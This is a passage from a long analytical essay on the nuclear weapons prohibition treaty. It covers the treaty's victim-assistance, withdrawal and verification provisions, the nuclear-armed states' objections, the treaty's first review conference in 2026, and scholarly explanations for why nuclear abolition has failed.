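Articles 6 and 7 reflect the humanitarian campaign most directly. Members must give medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under their jurisdiction harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons. They must also take steps to clean up contaminated land.

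The treaty puts the first duty to deal with the damage on the affected country rather than the one that exploded the bombs. Its members include Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested hundreds of weapons, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested theirs. A member that has used or tested nuclear weapons has a responsibility to help, but the countries that did most of the testing have not joined. Other members "in a position to do so" must provide money and expertise. In 2022 the members agreed to discuss a trust fund and to ask non-members for information about any help they were giving.

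The withdrawal clause copies the NPT's but requires 12 months' notice instead of three. If a member is fighting a war when the 12 months end, it must keep obeying the treaty until the war is over. An early draft required only three months, and some delegations wanted no right to leave at all. The longer period would give other countries more warning, but it would not stop a government that had decided to break out of the treaty.

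Two-thirds of the members can adopt an amendment at a meeting, though it binds only those that ratify it. No country or group has the veto that the five nuclear-weapon states hold over changes to the NPT.

### Who would verify disarmament

Under Article 4, a "competent international authority" would negotiate each country's disarmament plan and confirm that the weapons were gone. The treaty doesn't name this authority or specify how it would inspect warheads or what it would be allowed to see. It could be the IAEA, a new organisation or more than one body.

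The negotiators had practical reasons for leaving this out. They had no preparatory committee or technical experts' group, and Mukhatzhanova writes that the lack of expertise was evident when they worked on elimination and safeguards. Whyte Gómez kept the language on these subjects simple and said it would need further work. A full verification system would also have taken far longer than the few weeks they had.

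But it was also part of the strategy. Supporters had always planned to establish the prohibition first and negotiate the details of elimination later, when nuclear-armed states were ready to take part. They could hardly have settled those details first, because inspectors can't check a warhead without its owner's help, and no nuclear-armed state joined the negotiations. The General Assembly's mandate did call for a treaty "leading towards" total elimination, so the text had to include some route to it, which Article 4 outlines.

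The drawback is that a government thinking of joining can't know what inspections it would face, or whether its rivals would face equally good ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, sets out its inspections in detail and created an organisation to carry them out. Negotiating it took more than a decade, with the cooperation of the United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles. Governments that wanted a nuclear ban in 2017 could have waited for similar cooperation, but they had no reason to expect it.

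The members decided at their 2022 meeting that they did not yet have to choose an authority. They set up a working group under Mexico and New Zealand to develop the idea, and a scientific advisory group of up to 15 people. If a nuclear-armed state joined before they had chosen, the UN secretary-general would have to call an extraordinary meeting. The new member could send its plan to the others within the required 60 days, but it could not negotiate the plan until they had created or appointed an authority to negotiate with.

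## Why the nuclear-armed states refuse the treaty and what it has changed

All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks that produced the prohibition treaty, and none has signed it. Several also tried to keep other governments out, and they gave their reasons in a few short documents between 2016 and 2020.

### What the governments wrote

On 17 October 2016, ten days before the UN's disarmament committee voted on whether to hold talks on banning nuclear weapons, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper on the military effects of a ban. According to ICAN (2016), the United States asked them to vote no and "not to merely abstain", and to stay away if the talks went ahead. Every NATO member except the Netherlands voted no.

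*NATO Shores Up Hegemonial Power Through Nuke Deterrence* (Hall, 2016), a campaigner's account, quotes the paper at length. American officials found that at least nine of the ban supporters' proposed provisions would make it harder to protect allies. The US Navy could not have kept its policy of refusing to confirm or deny that a ship is carrying nuclear weapons. Nuclear-capable bombers could no longer have made flights to reassure allies. An ally that signed might also have felt legally obliged to block all nuclear cooperation within NATO.

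On 7 July 2017, the day the conference adopted the treaty, the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it" (UN News, *UN conference adopts treaty banning nuclear weapons*). They added that their legal obligations would not change (London CND, *UK refuses to ‘sign, ratify or ever become party to’ nuclear ban*).

That addition had a legal purpose. Under customary law, a rule can bind countries that never signed a treaty about it if enough states follow the rule because they believe the law requires them to. A state that objects consistently while the rule is forming is usually exempt, so the nuclear powers have a reason to keep objecting. In December 2020, NATO members declared that they did not accept "any argument" that the treaty contributes to customary law.

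By October 2020 the treaty had 47 of the 50 ratifications it needed. American officials wrote to governments that had ratified it, telling them they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2020). None withdrew, and Honduras provided the fiftieth ratification three days after the story appeared.

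The Americans also claimed in the letter that the five original nuclear powers and NATO "stand unified" against the treaty's possible consequences. Before the 2016 vote, Russia's delegate had called nuclear weapons "absolutely legitimate" and predicted "fatal, destructive repercussions" if the committee approved the talks. China's position was less clear. It had abstained in that vote, and *Ban Treaty Set to Enter Into Force* (Kimball, 2020) reports that on the day Honduras ratified the treaty, China said its support for complete prohibition was "fundamentally in line" with the treaty's purposes. But in October 2018 China had joined the other four in stating that they would not support, sign or ratify the treaty, and it has since enlarged its arsenal faster than any other country.

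### Deterrence

The nuclear powers' main objection is that the treaty would undermine deterrence without removing the threats that they think make deterrence necessary. Christopher Ford, then a White House official, presented the American case in *Responding to the “Ban”* in August 2017. He argued that the treaty would not eliminate a single weapon, because no nuclear-armed state would join, but that it could weaken American promises to allies and so make war more likely. A Carnegie Endowment for International Peace commentary (2017) warned that weaker promises could endanger the Baltic states, embolden North Korea and encourage some allies to build their own bombs. It also said the United States had probably been wrong to react to the treaty with such hostility.

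American officials dismissed a ban without the nuclear powers as meaningless while warning allies about its military effects. ICAN sees a contradiction in this, but the two positions are compatible, because the treaty could put pressure on the Dutch or Japanese government without affecting the Russian one.

Supporters reply that deterrence works only if the risk of nuclear war persists, and that countries that never agreed to this risk have to live with it. At their March 2025 meeting, the treaty's members declared that deterrence "is posited on the very existence of nuclear risk" (Kuramitsu, 2025, *TPNW States Confront Escalating Nuclear Dangers*). Supporters are right about who bears the risk, but that doesn't show that the world would be safer if only some of the nuclear-armed states disarmed, which is the outcome NATO fears.

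According to Chatham House (2021), a British research institute, NATO also expects security to improve before disarmament can happen, while the treaty's supporters think disarmament would itself improve security and that conditions will never be ideal. The INF Treaty partly supports the second view, because Reagan and Gorbachev signed it during the Cold War. But it required both the United States and the Soviet Union to give up missiles, whereas a nuclear-armed state that joined the prohibition treaty alone would have to disarm alone.

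Ford also criticised the withdrawal clause, because a member attacked during its notice period could not legally build nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's until the war ended. To him this sounded almost like "national suicide". In practice the clause might not restrain a member for long. The landmine treaty has a similar clause, and in 2025 Ukraine, which could not legally leave while at war, announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty doesn't provide for suspension.

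### Verification

In their 2020 letter, American officials complained that the prohibition treaty "turns back the clock on verification". Ford had made the same complaint about inspections of civilian nuclear industry. The minimum the treaty requires is the IAEA's standard agreement, which was in force in Iraq before 1991 while the country ran a secret weapons programme. Ford found it "appalling" that the negotiators had not also required the Additional Protocol.

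But the NPT doesn't require it either, and members of the prohibition treaty can't drop stricter inspections they already have. Thomas Hajnoczi, an Austrian diplomat, argues that this rule strengthens the existing system. On civilian inspections, then, the treaty is at least as strict as the NPT, though the negotiators missed a chance to raise the standard.

Ford's objection about dismantling warheads is stronger. He called it "magical thinking" to expect the treaty to provide a framework for dismantling them, since it leaves all the important questions for later. He also pointed out that the ban on assistance could stop one nuclear-armed member from helping to remove another's weapons. The ban on receiving nuclear weapons might cause a similar problem by preventing a member from accepting another state's warheads, as Russia did when Ukraine disarmed in the 1990s. Members could probably fix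 these faults if a nuclear-armed state wanted to join, but they would need its technical help, and no such state has offered any so far.

### Harm to the NPT

The nuclear powers also claim that the prohibition treaty will damage the NPT. Part of the dispute is about the new treaty's Article 18, which leaves members' obligations under earlier agreements intact "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". Critics think this makes the NPT subordinate to the new treaty. A Swiss government report in 2018 found no legal conflict between the two. Beatrice Fihn, who then led ICAN, called the nuclear powers' claims "straightforward lies".

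Chatham House thinks NATO's real concern is the political risk that governments will come to see the new treaty as an alternative to the NPT. Ford called the new treaty "a competitor regime". More than five years after it took effect, no country has left the NPT for it.

The United States, Britain and France also warned in 2016 that a ban would make consensus "impossible" at the next NPT review conference. That conference and the next both failed to reach consensus, but because of disputes over Ukraine and Iran. The prohibition treaty may have worsened the mood, though that would be hard to measure.

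### Pressure on democracies

Ford accused the treaty's supporters of "a pernicious false equivalency" between the United States and nuclear-armed states that, in his view, want to overturn the world order and are not representative democracies. NATO officials are also frustrated, according to Chatham House, that campaigners concentrate on Western democracies. They would like to see the same effort directed at Russia, China and North Korea.

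The treaty's rules are the same for every state, and Hall answers that it challenges deterrence for all of them, not only the United States. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, replied to the American paper in *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016), which adds that an alliance of democracies has to listen to its own parliaments and citizens. The Dutch government joined the treaty talks largely because parliament had told it to.

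These replies defend the campaigners' right to apply pressure where they can, but the pressure remains unequal. Nobody can organise a mass movement against nuclear weapons in Pyongyang, and Russia's parliament would not force the government into talks against Vladimir Putin's wishes. If the campaign succeeded only in the West, it could produce the imbalance NATO fears. So far, though, no Western government has given up a nuclear weapon or left the American nuclear umbrella because of the treaty.

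### Why protected allies stay out

None of NATO's members has joined the treaty. Those that host American bombs would have to send them back if they joined, but the legal obstacle for the other allies is less clear. The Japan Times (2017) said that the ban on threatening to use nuclear weapons makes the treaty harder for allies under nuclear protection to support. Chatham House doubts that merely having a policy of deterrence counts as a threat under international law, but thinks that supporting the policy might count as encouraging a forbidden act. A Harvard study cited by Chatham House concluded that a member of the treaty would have to renounce nuclear protection but could remain in an alliance with a nuclear-armed state.

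Kazakhstan belongs to a Russian-led military alliance, yet it has joined the treaty and presided over the members' 2025 meeting. NATO also allows some variety in its members' nuclear policies. Norway has long refused to let nuclear-armed ships into its waters in peacetime and has kept the alliance's protection.

Joining the treaty would probably cause a NATO member more political trouble than legal trouble. It could hardly keep its seat on the Nuclear Planning Group, where allies discuss nuclear policy, and the other allies could punish it on unrelated matters. Norway hosted the Oslo conference in 2013, but by 2016 it had a different government and voted against the treaty talks. Its foreign minister, Børge Brende, explained that Norway would not support proposals that would weaken NATO, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Norway votes against nuclear disarmament resolution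 in the UN* (2016).

Allied governments also value the American nuclear guarantee in its own right. According to a speech published by NATO, the guarantee made the NPT possible by giving allies the confidence to do without their own nuclear weapons. Politicians seem to find it easier to support the prohibition treaty after they leave office. War on the Rocks mentions a letter in which 56 former leaders of NATO countries supported it.

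For a while some allies compromised by attending the treaty's meetings as observers, who can speak but not vote. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway went to the first meeting in Vienna in 2022. All but the Netherlands returned in 2023. In March 2025 only Albania came, and it left after the first day. A NATO diplomat told the Hiroshima newspaper Chugoku Shimbun that the allies had consulted one another and decided to skip the meeting. Japan stayed away as well, although a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors had won the Nobel Peace Prize a few months earlier.

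Russia's invasion of Ukraine doesn't fully explain this retreat, because the invasion began four months before the Vienna meeting. By March 2025 the allies also had to worry that Donald Trump might not defend them. During the meeting that month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, offered to discuss extending France's nuclear protection to other European countries. Governments that feared losing their nuclear guarantee probably did not want to be seen at a conference that opposed such guarantees.

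### Members, money and public opinion

When the review conference opened on 30 November 2026, the treaty had 75 members, and another 26 countries had signed without ratifying, according to allAfrica. Together these 101 countries are a majority of the world's states, as the president of the UN General Assembly said, but the 26 signatories are not yet bound by the treaty's rules, and the 75 members make up less than two-fifths of the UN.

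Growth in the treaty's membership has slowed. It rose from 50 countries in October 2020 to 73 in March 2025, or about five a year, but only two more joined in the next 20 months. The total is well below the 122 countries that voted for the text in 2017. Several governments that voted yes may have had more urgent laws to pass, since ratification usually requires parliamentary time and brings a small country little immediate benefit.

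Campaigners have had some success with investors. ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons, though Norway's sovereign wealth fund had been excluding such companies since 2006, well before the treaty. PAX and ICAN counted 338 financial institutions with substantial investments in nuclear weapons companies in 2021 and 260 in their 2025 report, *At Great Cost*. Yet the value of investors' shares and bonds in these companies rose from $477 billion in the previous report to $514 billion. Many of the companies mostly make other things, so the totals are a poor measure of spending on nuclear weapons, but they do show that the companies had no trouble finding investors.

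The nuclear powers' arguments against the treaty can change public opinion, at least within a survey. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons ran an experiment with a national sample of 1,219 Americans. Before answering, some randomly chosen participants read the US government's arguments against the treaty, and others read about other people's views. Americans largely favoured the treaty to begin with, and both kinds of message could reduce their support.

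The three researchers had published a similar experiment in 2020, with 1,333 people in Japan. About 75% wanted Japan to join the treaty, and neither the government's arguments nor social pressure turned the majority against it. But Japan has not joined. A government can evidently ignore even a large majority on this subject, perhaps because few people base their vote on it.

### Arsenals and doctrine

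The treaty has had no visible effect on the nuclear-armed states' weapons or plans. In March 2021, less than two months after it came into force, Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. Russia announced in 2023 that it was moving nuclear weapons into Belarus, and in 2024 it widened the circumstances in which it might use its nuclear arsenal. All nine states are modernising their arsenals.

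Russia's war, China's build-up and doubts about American protection are much likelier causes of this than the treaty. Supporters did not expect quick results either. Fihn predicted in 2020 that pressure on the nuclear-armed states would grow "over time", but she set no date, so the prediction is hard to test. So far, the dependence on nuclear weapons that the treaty was supposed to stigmatise has increased, even among governments whose citizens tell pollsters they want a ban.

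### The first review conference

The treaty's members met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 for its first review conference. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. The NPT's members had met in the same city six months earlier and failed to agree on anything. Agreement was easier for the prohibition treaty's members because every state with a vote had already renounced nuclear weapons.

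The treaty's members rejected deterrence in the declaration and called nuclear weapons "an acute and fundamental threat to the security of every state", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*. They also promised to talk to countries outside the treaty. Akira Kawasaki, a Japanese campaigner, writes that the declaration lists several alarming developments, including talk that normalises the spread of nuclear weapons. He sees an example in Japan, where some politicians want to relax the policy of keeping nuclear weapons off the country's territory.

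*Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (Parke, 2026) reports that more countries took part in the treaty's first review conference than in any earlier meeting. *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (Perera, 2026), a blogger's analysis, counts 46 observers, up from 31 the year before. Australia, which relies on American nuclear protection, was represented by the deputy speaker of its lower house. Perera adds that Djibouti, Madagascar and Mozambique indicated they would soon join the treaty.

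The most practical decision was to set up a voluntary mechanism to help people harmed by nuclear explosions. Perera describes a database, run by the UN's disarmament office, that will match countries needing assistance with those offering it. The members also adopted guidelines on helping victims of different ages and sexes, made their scientific advisory group permanent, and agreed on a plan to recruit more countries. They will meet again in late 2028, with Indonesia as chair.

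The treaty's member states did not create the international trust fund they had been discussing since 2022. In 2025 they asked for a report on it by July 2026, and now they have referred the question to a committee. The database can help only if someone offers money or expertise, and the countries that did most of the nuclear testing are outside the treaty.

On 1 December, during the conference, the French National Assembly passed a reform of the law that compensates victims of France's nuclear tests. Perera treats the vote as a sign of the treaty's wider influence. The conference may have drawn attention to the vote, but France has had a compensation law since 2010, seven years before the treaty.

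### Whether stigma works without the holders

Supporters of the treaty often point to the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, which took effect without the United States, Russia or China. If those bans changed how countries outside them behaved, a nuclear ban might too. Proposals for countries without frontier AI to lead a ban on it rest on the same hope.

| | Landmines (1997) | Cluster munitions (2008) | Nuclear weapons (2017) |
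|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that owned the weapon when they joined | Dozens, including Britain, France and Germany | Dozens, including Britain, France and Germany | None |
| NATO members in the treaty | Nearly all, until 2025 | Most | None |
| Withdrawals | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Lithuania | None |

The landmine and cluster munition bans influenced the United States for a time. It has barely used anti-personnel mines since 1991, and in 2014 it restricted their use to the Korean peninsula. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, after many investors began avoiding the business. But the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024, when it decided that Ukraine's military need was more important. Russia has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine, and there is little sign that the treaties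 restrained it.

The landmine and cluster munitions bans are also a weaker precedent because neither worked entirely without countries that had the weapons. Many of the countries that joined had stockpiles to destroy, and members of the landmine treaty have eliminated more than 55 million mines. The nuclear treaty has not removed any weapons, since none of its members had any when they joined. It also lacks the cluster munitions treaty's clause expressly allowing members to fight alongside allies that still use the weapons, which makes joining a much harder choice for NATO governments.

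Countries may leave a weapons treaty when they feel threatened. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Lithuania, Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland left the landmine treaty. All five border Russia and wanted the option of mining their frontiers against an invasion. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the landmine treaty, so the threat did not make leaving inevitable.

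Armies can replace landmines with other weapons at some cost, yet these five governments still decided they might need mines. The nuclear-armed states believe that no other weapon could do what theirs do, so stigma would have to overcome a much stronger attachment. The stigma against mines and cluster munitions had some influence on the United States, whose government has to answer to voters, investors and allies, but very little on Russia. If the stigma against nuclear weapons ever became strong enough to matter, Britain, France or the United States would probably feel it well before Russia, China or North Korea did, and NATO has been complaining about this imbalance.

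## Competing explanations of why abolition failed

Scholars and former officials give four main explanations for why the three attempts at abolition failed, and these lead to different advice. Someone who blames distrust between rivals will want to improve relations first, while someone who blames the existing treaties may want to stop relying on them.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

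One explanation is that rivals cannot trust one another once their nuclear arsenals reach zero, and Coe and Vaynman's model shows why inspections may not solve the problem. If distrust is the main obstacle, arsenals should shrink as hostility fades and grow when it returns. Dodge reads the history this way in a 2026 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, arguing that American officials wrongly expect arms control to improve relations, when agreements have usually come after hostility eased. Roberts, who worked on nuclear policy in Obama's Pentagon, likewise thinks disarmament needs conditions that the prohibition treaty does not supply (*On Creating the Conditions for Nuclear Disarmament*, 2019).

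A president may also want abolition but be unable to deliver it, because the armed forces, weapons laboratories, the legislature and allies can obstruct it. If this explains the failure, proposals should fail after leaders have agreed on them, and disarmament should be easiest for a country with a small weapons industry and no allies to reassure.

Several scholars instead blame the managed regime, the set of treaties, doctrines and habits that limits nuclear danger while the weapons remain. They think it weakens the demand for abolition by offering steps with no deadline and making the weapons seem tolerable. If they are right, each wave of discontent should end in new promises, after which the pressure drops and states keep their weapons.

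The last explanation is that abolition has a chance only under rare leaders or during short periods of public alarm. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) counts two times when American leaders seriously considered abolition, in 1946 and after the Cold War, and Reykjavik was arguably a third. Protest tends to grow when tension rises, which is when governments are least willing to disarm. The European Leadership Network's *A renaissance in disarmament* calls Gorbachev's leadership crucial to the agreements of his time and says disarmament slipped down the agenda from 1990.

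### How management might absorb the demand for zero

Many supporters of disarmament want to revive the cooperation of the late 1980s and 1990s. In *Who stole disarmament?*, Egeland (2020) thinks they are nostalgic for a past that never existed. In his account, the end of the Cold War did not put the world on course to eliminate nuclear weapons, because governments came to accept them as a hedge against "future uncertainties". He thinks overstating the progress of those years makes newer approaches, such as stigmatising the weapons, look unnecessary or harmful.

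*The Ideology of Nuclear Order* (Egeland 2021) traces abolition's failure to the 1960s. In the two previous decades, scholars and diplomats had seriously discussed world government, complete disarmament and shared ownership of the bomb. American officials then settled on a middle course of deterrence, cautious arms control and guarantees to allies. Egeland calls this an ideology, meaning a mental map people use to make sense of the world, not necessarily a delusion. It includes abolition as a distant "vision" but treats almost any real change as dangerous. He accepts that many who hold it sincerely want eventual disarmament. He counts Shultz, Perry, Kissinger and Nunn as its most prominent spokesmen, although their 2007 article called for a world without nuclear weapons.

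His main evidence is that after more than fifty years, governments have completed none of the steps that were supposed to lead to abolition, including the test ban, an end to making bomb material, promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and a full accounting of stocks. But other explanations fit these failures too. The US Senate's rejection of the test ban looks like domestic blocking. Pakistan has long blocked talks on bomb material because it fears being left with a smaller stock than India, which looks like distrust.

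In *A Hegemonic Nuclear Order*, Ritchie (2019) explains more fully how absorption would work. He borrows from the political theorist Robert Cox, who argued that a dominant order lasts when material power, institutions and ideas support one another and the weaker side broadly consents. Institutions win that consent by applying common rules, co-opting dissenters and absorbing opposing ideas. Ritchie argues that the NPT's review conferences help win consent for its hierarchy, and that arms control displaced disarmament as the way to reduce nuclear danger. Even the countries behind the prohibition treaty treat the NPT as sacrosanct and justify their own treaty as a way of carrying out Article VI of the NPT.

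Egeland's 2025 book on disarmament diplomacy makes the idea easier to check. According to Egel's review, *A History of Nuclear Haves and Have-Nots* (2025), Egeland finds repeated crises in which non-nuclear states lost faith in the system and the nuclear powers tried to calm them with reforms and promises. These measures worked better when the critics still thought the system was legitimate. Article VI was an early example, because it let non-nuclear states describe themselves as "equal in waiting".

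The promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010 fit this pattern, and by 2017 they no longer satisfied the 122 states that voted for a ban. Yet the nuclear-armed states kept their weapons. If the arsenals had survived because non-nuclear states were patient, the loss of that patience should have made some difference by now. Absorption may explain why the non-nuclear states waited so long to act, but it does not show that acting sooner would have worked.

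The patience of voters in the nuclear-armed states may matter more. In the 1950s, fallout from ever-larger tests frightened many Americans. Activists founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy in 1957, and within a year it had 130 chapters and 25,000 members, according to Carnegie Endowment (2008). This pressure helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. Testing moved underground, the fallout declined, and the world's arsenals did not peak until 1986. The treaty is probably the best example of absorption, though it also gave the protesters much of what they had asked for and spared people a real health risk.

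The current version of the middle course is "risk reduction", in which governments that disagree about abolition work together to make nuclear war less likely. *The false promise of nuclear risk reduction* (Pelopidas and Egeland, 2024) argues that this is a poor framework for anyone who wants disarmament. Their OUPblog post, *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us*, summarises three reasons. Nobody knows enough to estimate the risk, because governments keep so much secret and a single error could be disastrous. Thinking in terms of risk makes officials too confident that they can control a crisis. And the idea is so vague that people have used it to argue for deep cuts, for new weapons and for a return to nuclear testing. Pelopidas and Egeland add that deterrence needs some risk to remain, as the prohibition treaty's members also argue.

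Pelopidas and Egeland do not oppose hotlines or electronic locks on warheads, but they think supporters should argue for such measures directly instead of inviting a debate about unmeasurable risks. In Duck of Minerva's *"Peacecraft" and the Nuclear Policy Dilemma*, a policy analyst similarly complains that experts who defer to deterrence end up recommending hotlines while the United States spends more than $1.7 trillion on modernisation.

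The point about measurement also weakens part of the case for abolition. If nobody can estimate the risk of nuclear war, nobody can calculate whether a disarmed world would be safer, or say how much weight to give Schelling's fear of a race to rearm. Pelopidas and Egeland would base the case on explicit moral commitments or a general ethic of restraint. That avoids the need for a risk estimate, but it is unlikely to persuade a government that believes deterrence saves lives.

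### What management achieved

Defenders of arms control can point out that the world's arsenals have fallen by about four-fifths since 1986, while neither Global Zero nor the prohibition treaty has removed a warhead. Global Governance Forum (2024) describes how test bans and US-Soviet treaties gradually built up to a "great nuclear settlement" and helped former rivals become partners in securing nuclear weapons. The Montreal Review's *The Perfect as the Enemy of the Good* dates the high point to 5 December 1994, when Ukraine joined the NPT and START could take effect.

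Treaties account for only part of the cuts in nuclear warheads. The number of warheads is a poor indicator of the chance of war, but it does affect how many people a war would kill.

It is harder to say whether management prevented any wars. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers did use arms control to try to prevent war. In his account, they wanted to contain challenges to their joint dominance because they feared that losing it would make a conflict between them more likely. This gives some support to both sides of the debate, since Ritchie also thinks that arms control protected the strongest states' position. But Cameron's argument is about the negotiators' aims, and whether they succeeded is as hard to establish as whether deterrence did. Abolition campaigns can't claim to have prevented a war either, though they never controlled any weapons.

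The critics tend to undervalue the American and Soviet cuts. Egeland (2017) notes in *The Road to Prohibition* that no warhead has ever been dismantled as a direct result of multilateral negotiations. That is a fair criticism of UN diplomacy, but the Americans and Soviets dismantled tens of thousands of warheads without such negotiations. Egel thinks Egeland's approach misses some of this progress because it ties disarmament to the non-nuclear states' wish for equal status. Those states scorned SALT I, the first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, even though it took effect, and welcomed SALT II, which never did.

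The better argument against relying on the cuts is that they do not necessarily lead to zero. Egeland (2022) points out in *A theory of nuclear disarmament* that a government can reduce its arsenal without questioning deterrence. Weapons companies can prosper as numbers fall, because each new generation of weapons costs more per unit. British leaders have boasted about how small their arsenal is while treating it as part of the country's identity as a world power. Egeland therefore sees an enormous difference between "dismantling British bombs and dismantling The British Bomb". He accepts, however, that a smaller arsenal supports a smaller lobby, which could make it easier to eliminate the last weapons.

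Anyone who blames management for the failure of abolition also has to show that the demand for zero would have got further without it. Reykjavik is the best place to look for evidence for this, but the evidence there is weak, because work on eliminating missiles had stopped months before the INF Treaty was ready to sign.

### Why the 1990s stopped short of zero

If distrust between rivals was the main obstacle to abolition, the 1990s should have been the best chance for it. Most of the fall in warheads since 1986 did happen in that decade, as this explanation predicts, so Schell was too harsh when he asked at the end of the decade, in *Second Age Nuclear Danger*, "Why has peace been worse for nuclear disarmament than cold war?" The explanation accounts less well for where the cuts were meant to stop. Under the Pentagon's 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States planned to keep more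 than 10,000 warheads indefinitely, even if all the planned treaties took effect, according to Carnegie Endowment (1999). No other country except Russia had more than several hundred.

A supporter of the distrust explanation could answer that governments prepare for future enemies as well as present ones. Russia's later conduct makes that look wiser than it did in 1999. But if any conceivable enemy counts, the explanation implies that no country would ever disarm, and four did so in the 1990s or just before. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, also notes that far more states have legally given up the option of nuclear weapons than have kept it. The explanation is testable only if it refers to actual rivalries, and those evidently did not require 10,000 American warheads, because the United States has since cut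 its total to about 5,000.

CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* attributes the end of the "golden era" partly to new rivals. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea fired a long-range missile that August. These events may have ended the opportunity, but they can't explain why Washington and Moscow made so little use of it in the previous six or seven years.

Domestic interests better explain why abolition failed in the 1990s. The American weapons complex employed tens of thousands of scientists and technicians, and keeping the arsenal cost $25 billion a year. Egeland's account also fits, because governments redescribed the weapons as a hedge and the non-nuclear states made the NPT permanent in 1995. The account based on leaders and alarm fits too, since the public had largely stopped worrying about nuclear war and neither Clinton nor Yeltsin had a plan to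 eliminate nuclear weapons. The Nation's *Gone Nuclear* claims that American diplomats encouraged Yeltsin to keep Russia's arsenal. They certainly wanted one government instead of four to control the Soviet weapons, but that doesn't mean they wanted Russia to keep them forever.

### Reykjavik and the countries that disarmed

Reykjavik shows that two willing leaders are not enough to abolish nuclear weapons. No general or senator stopped Reagan and Gorbachev during the final session, so a simple version of the blocking explanation does not fit. Their dispute over missile defence is what the distrust explanation predicts. But if Podvig is right about the Soviet defence industry, domestic opponents also influenced the negotiation from outside the room. If they had signed, the Joint Chiefs and the allies would probably have resisted the agreement much as they resisted Reagan's narrower plan.

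All four explanations can account for South Africa's successful disarmament. Its main threats were receding. It had a small weapons programme, no nuclear-armed ally to reassure, and a president who was already dismantling the political system. It was also not one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised under the NPT, so it had no excuse under that regime to keep the bomb.

De Klerk may have faced more resistance than Kelley's history suggests. Research reviewed by Egeland describes firm private opposition from parts of the military and intelligence services, the Atomic Energy Corporation and the state arms company. The bomb program's secrecy helped him either way, because South Africans had never been told that the bomb kept them safe, so nobody had to persuade them otherwise.

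Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine are harder to explain by distrust. All three gave up nuclear weapons when they had reason to fear Russia, while Russia, which had no threatening neighbours of comparable strength, kept its own. Moscow held the launch codes for the long-range weapons, but Egeland points out that Belarus and Ukraine also controlled many short-range ones that needed no codes. But none of the three had a complete weapons industry to lobby for keeping the weapons, and both Washington and Moscow pressed Ukraine to disarm. None of the four explanations includes this kind of pressure from stronger countries. It may have mattered a great deal, and nobody can apply it to the United States, Russia or China in the same way.

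The NPT encouraged these four countries to disarm. South Africa's foreign ministry expected joining to make the country a respected member of the international community, and a Ukrainian official called membership "a kind of passport". But officials in Britain, France and Russia have cited the same treaty as proof that they may keep their weapons. The managed regime can therefore help to disarm countries outside the five while making the five less likely to disarm.

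Egeland defines a "hard case" of disarmament as one in which a state gives up its whole arsenal despite a weapons industry with much to lose and a public culture that values the bomb. No country has done this. He finds a closer parallel in Britain's abolition of the slave trade in 1807, when campaigners defeated rich and well-connected interests during the Napoleonic Wars. Sweden, which never had a bomb, also gave up its nuclear weapons programme during a Soviet build-up, after a bitter domestic argument. From these and other cases, he concludes that stigma is necessary for disarmament.

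The abolition of the slave trade is good evidence that campaigners can beat a powerful lobby. It is weaker evidence about security, because ending the trade might have cost Britain money but did not expose it to attack by a country that kept trading. Egeland points out that analysts who blame distrust often use arms agreements as the sign that relations have improved, so the supposed cause is not independent of the effect. The claim about stigma has the same problem, since almost any government that gives up a weapon will say that standards have changed.

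The table compares the main cases with the four explanations.

| Case | Distrust at zero | Blocking at home or by allies | Absorption by the managed regime | Leaders and alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reykjavik, 1986 | Fits: Gorbachev feared a shield against a shrinking arsenal | Fits mainly afterwards | Weak: other obstacles came first | Explains the attempt but not its failure |
| United States and Russia, 1990s | Explains the cuts but not the planned stopping point | Fits | Fits | Fits: little alarm, no plan for zero |
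| South Africa, from 1990 | Fits: threats were receding | Fits: small, secret programme | Fits: no recognised status to protect | Fits: reforming president |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, 1990s | Poor fit: they had reason to fear Russia | Fits: no complete weapons industry | Fits: no recognised status to protect | Fits: newly independent states |
| Global Zero, from 2008 | Fits: Russia objected to missile defences | Fits: the Senate's price for New START | Partly fits: Obama adopted the goal without the date | Mixed: sympathetic president, little alarm |
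| Prohibition treaty, from 2017 | Fits: no nuclear-armed state will disarm alone | Fits: NATO discouraged members from joining | Explains the long wait but not what followed | Says little |

### Sears on threats to all humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, asked why states repeatedly fail to act on dangers that could destroy civilisation. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the abstracts of his main works. His dissertation builds on the theory of securitization, in which a problem becomes a security matter once someone persuades an audience that it threatens survival and requires extraordinary measures. Scholars call this macrosecuritization when the threat is to humanity rather than to one nation.

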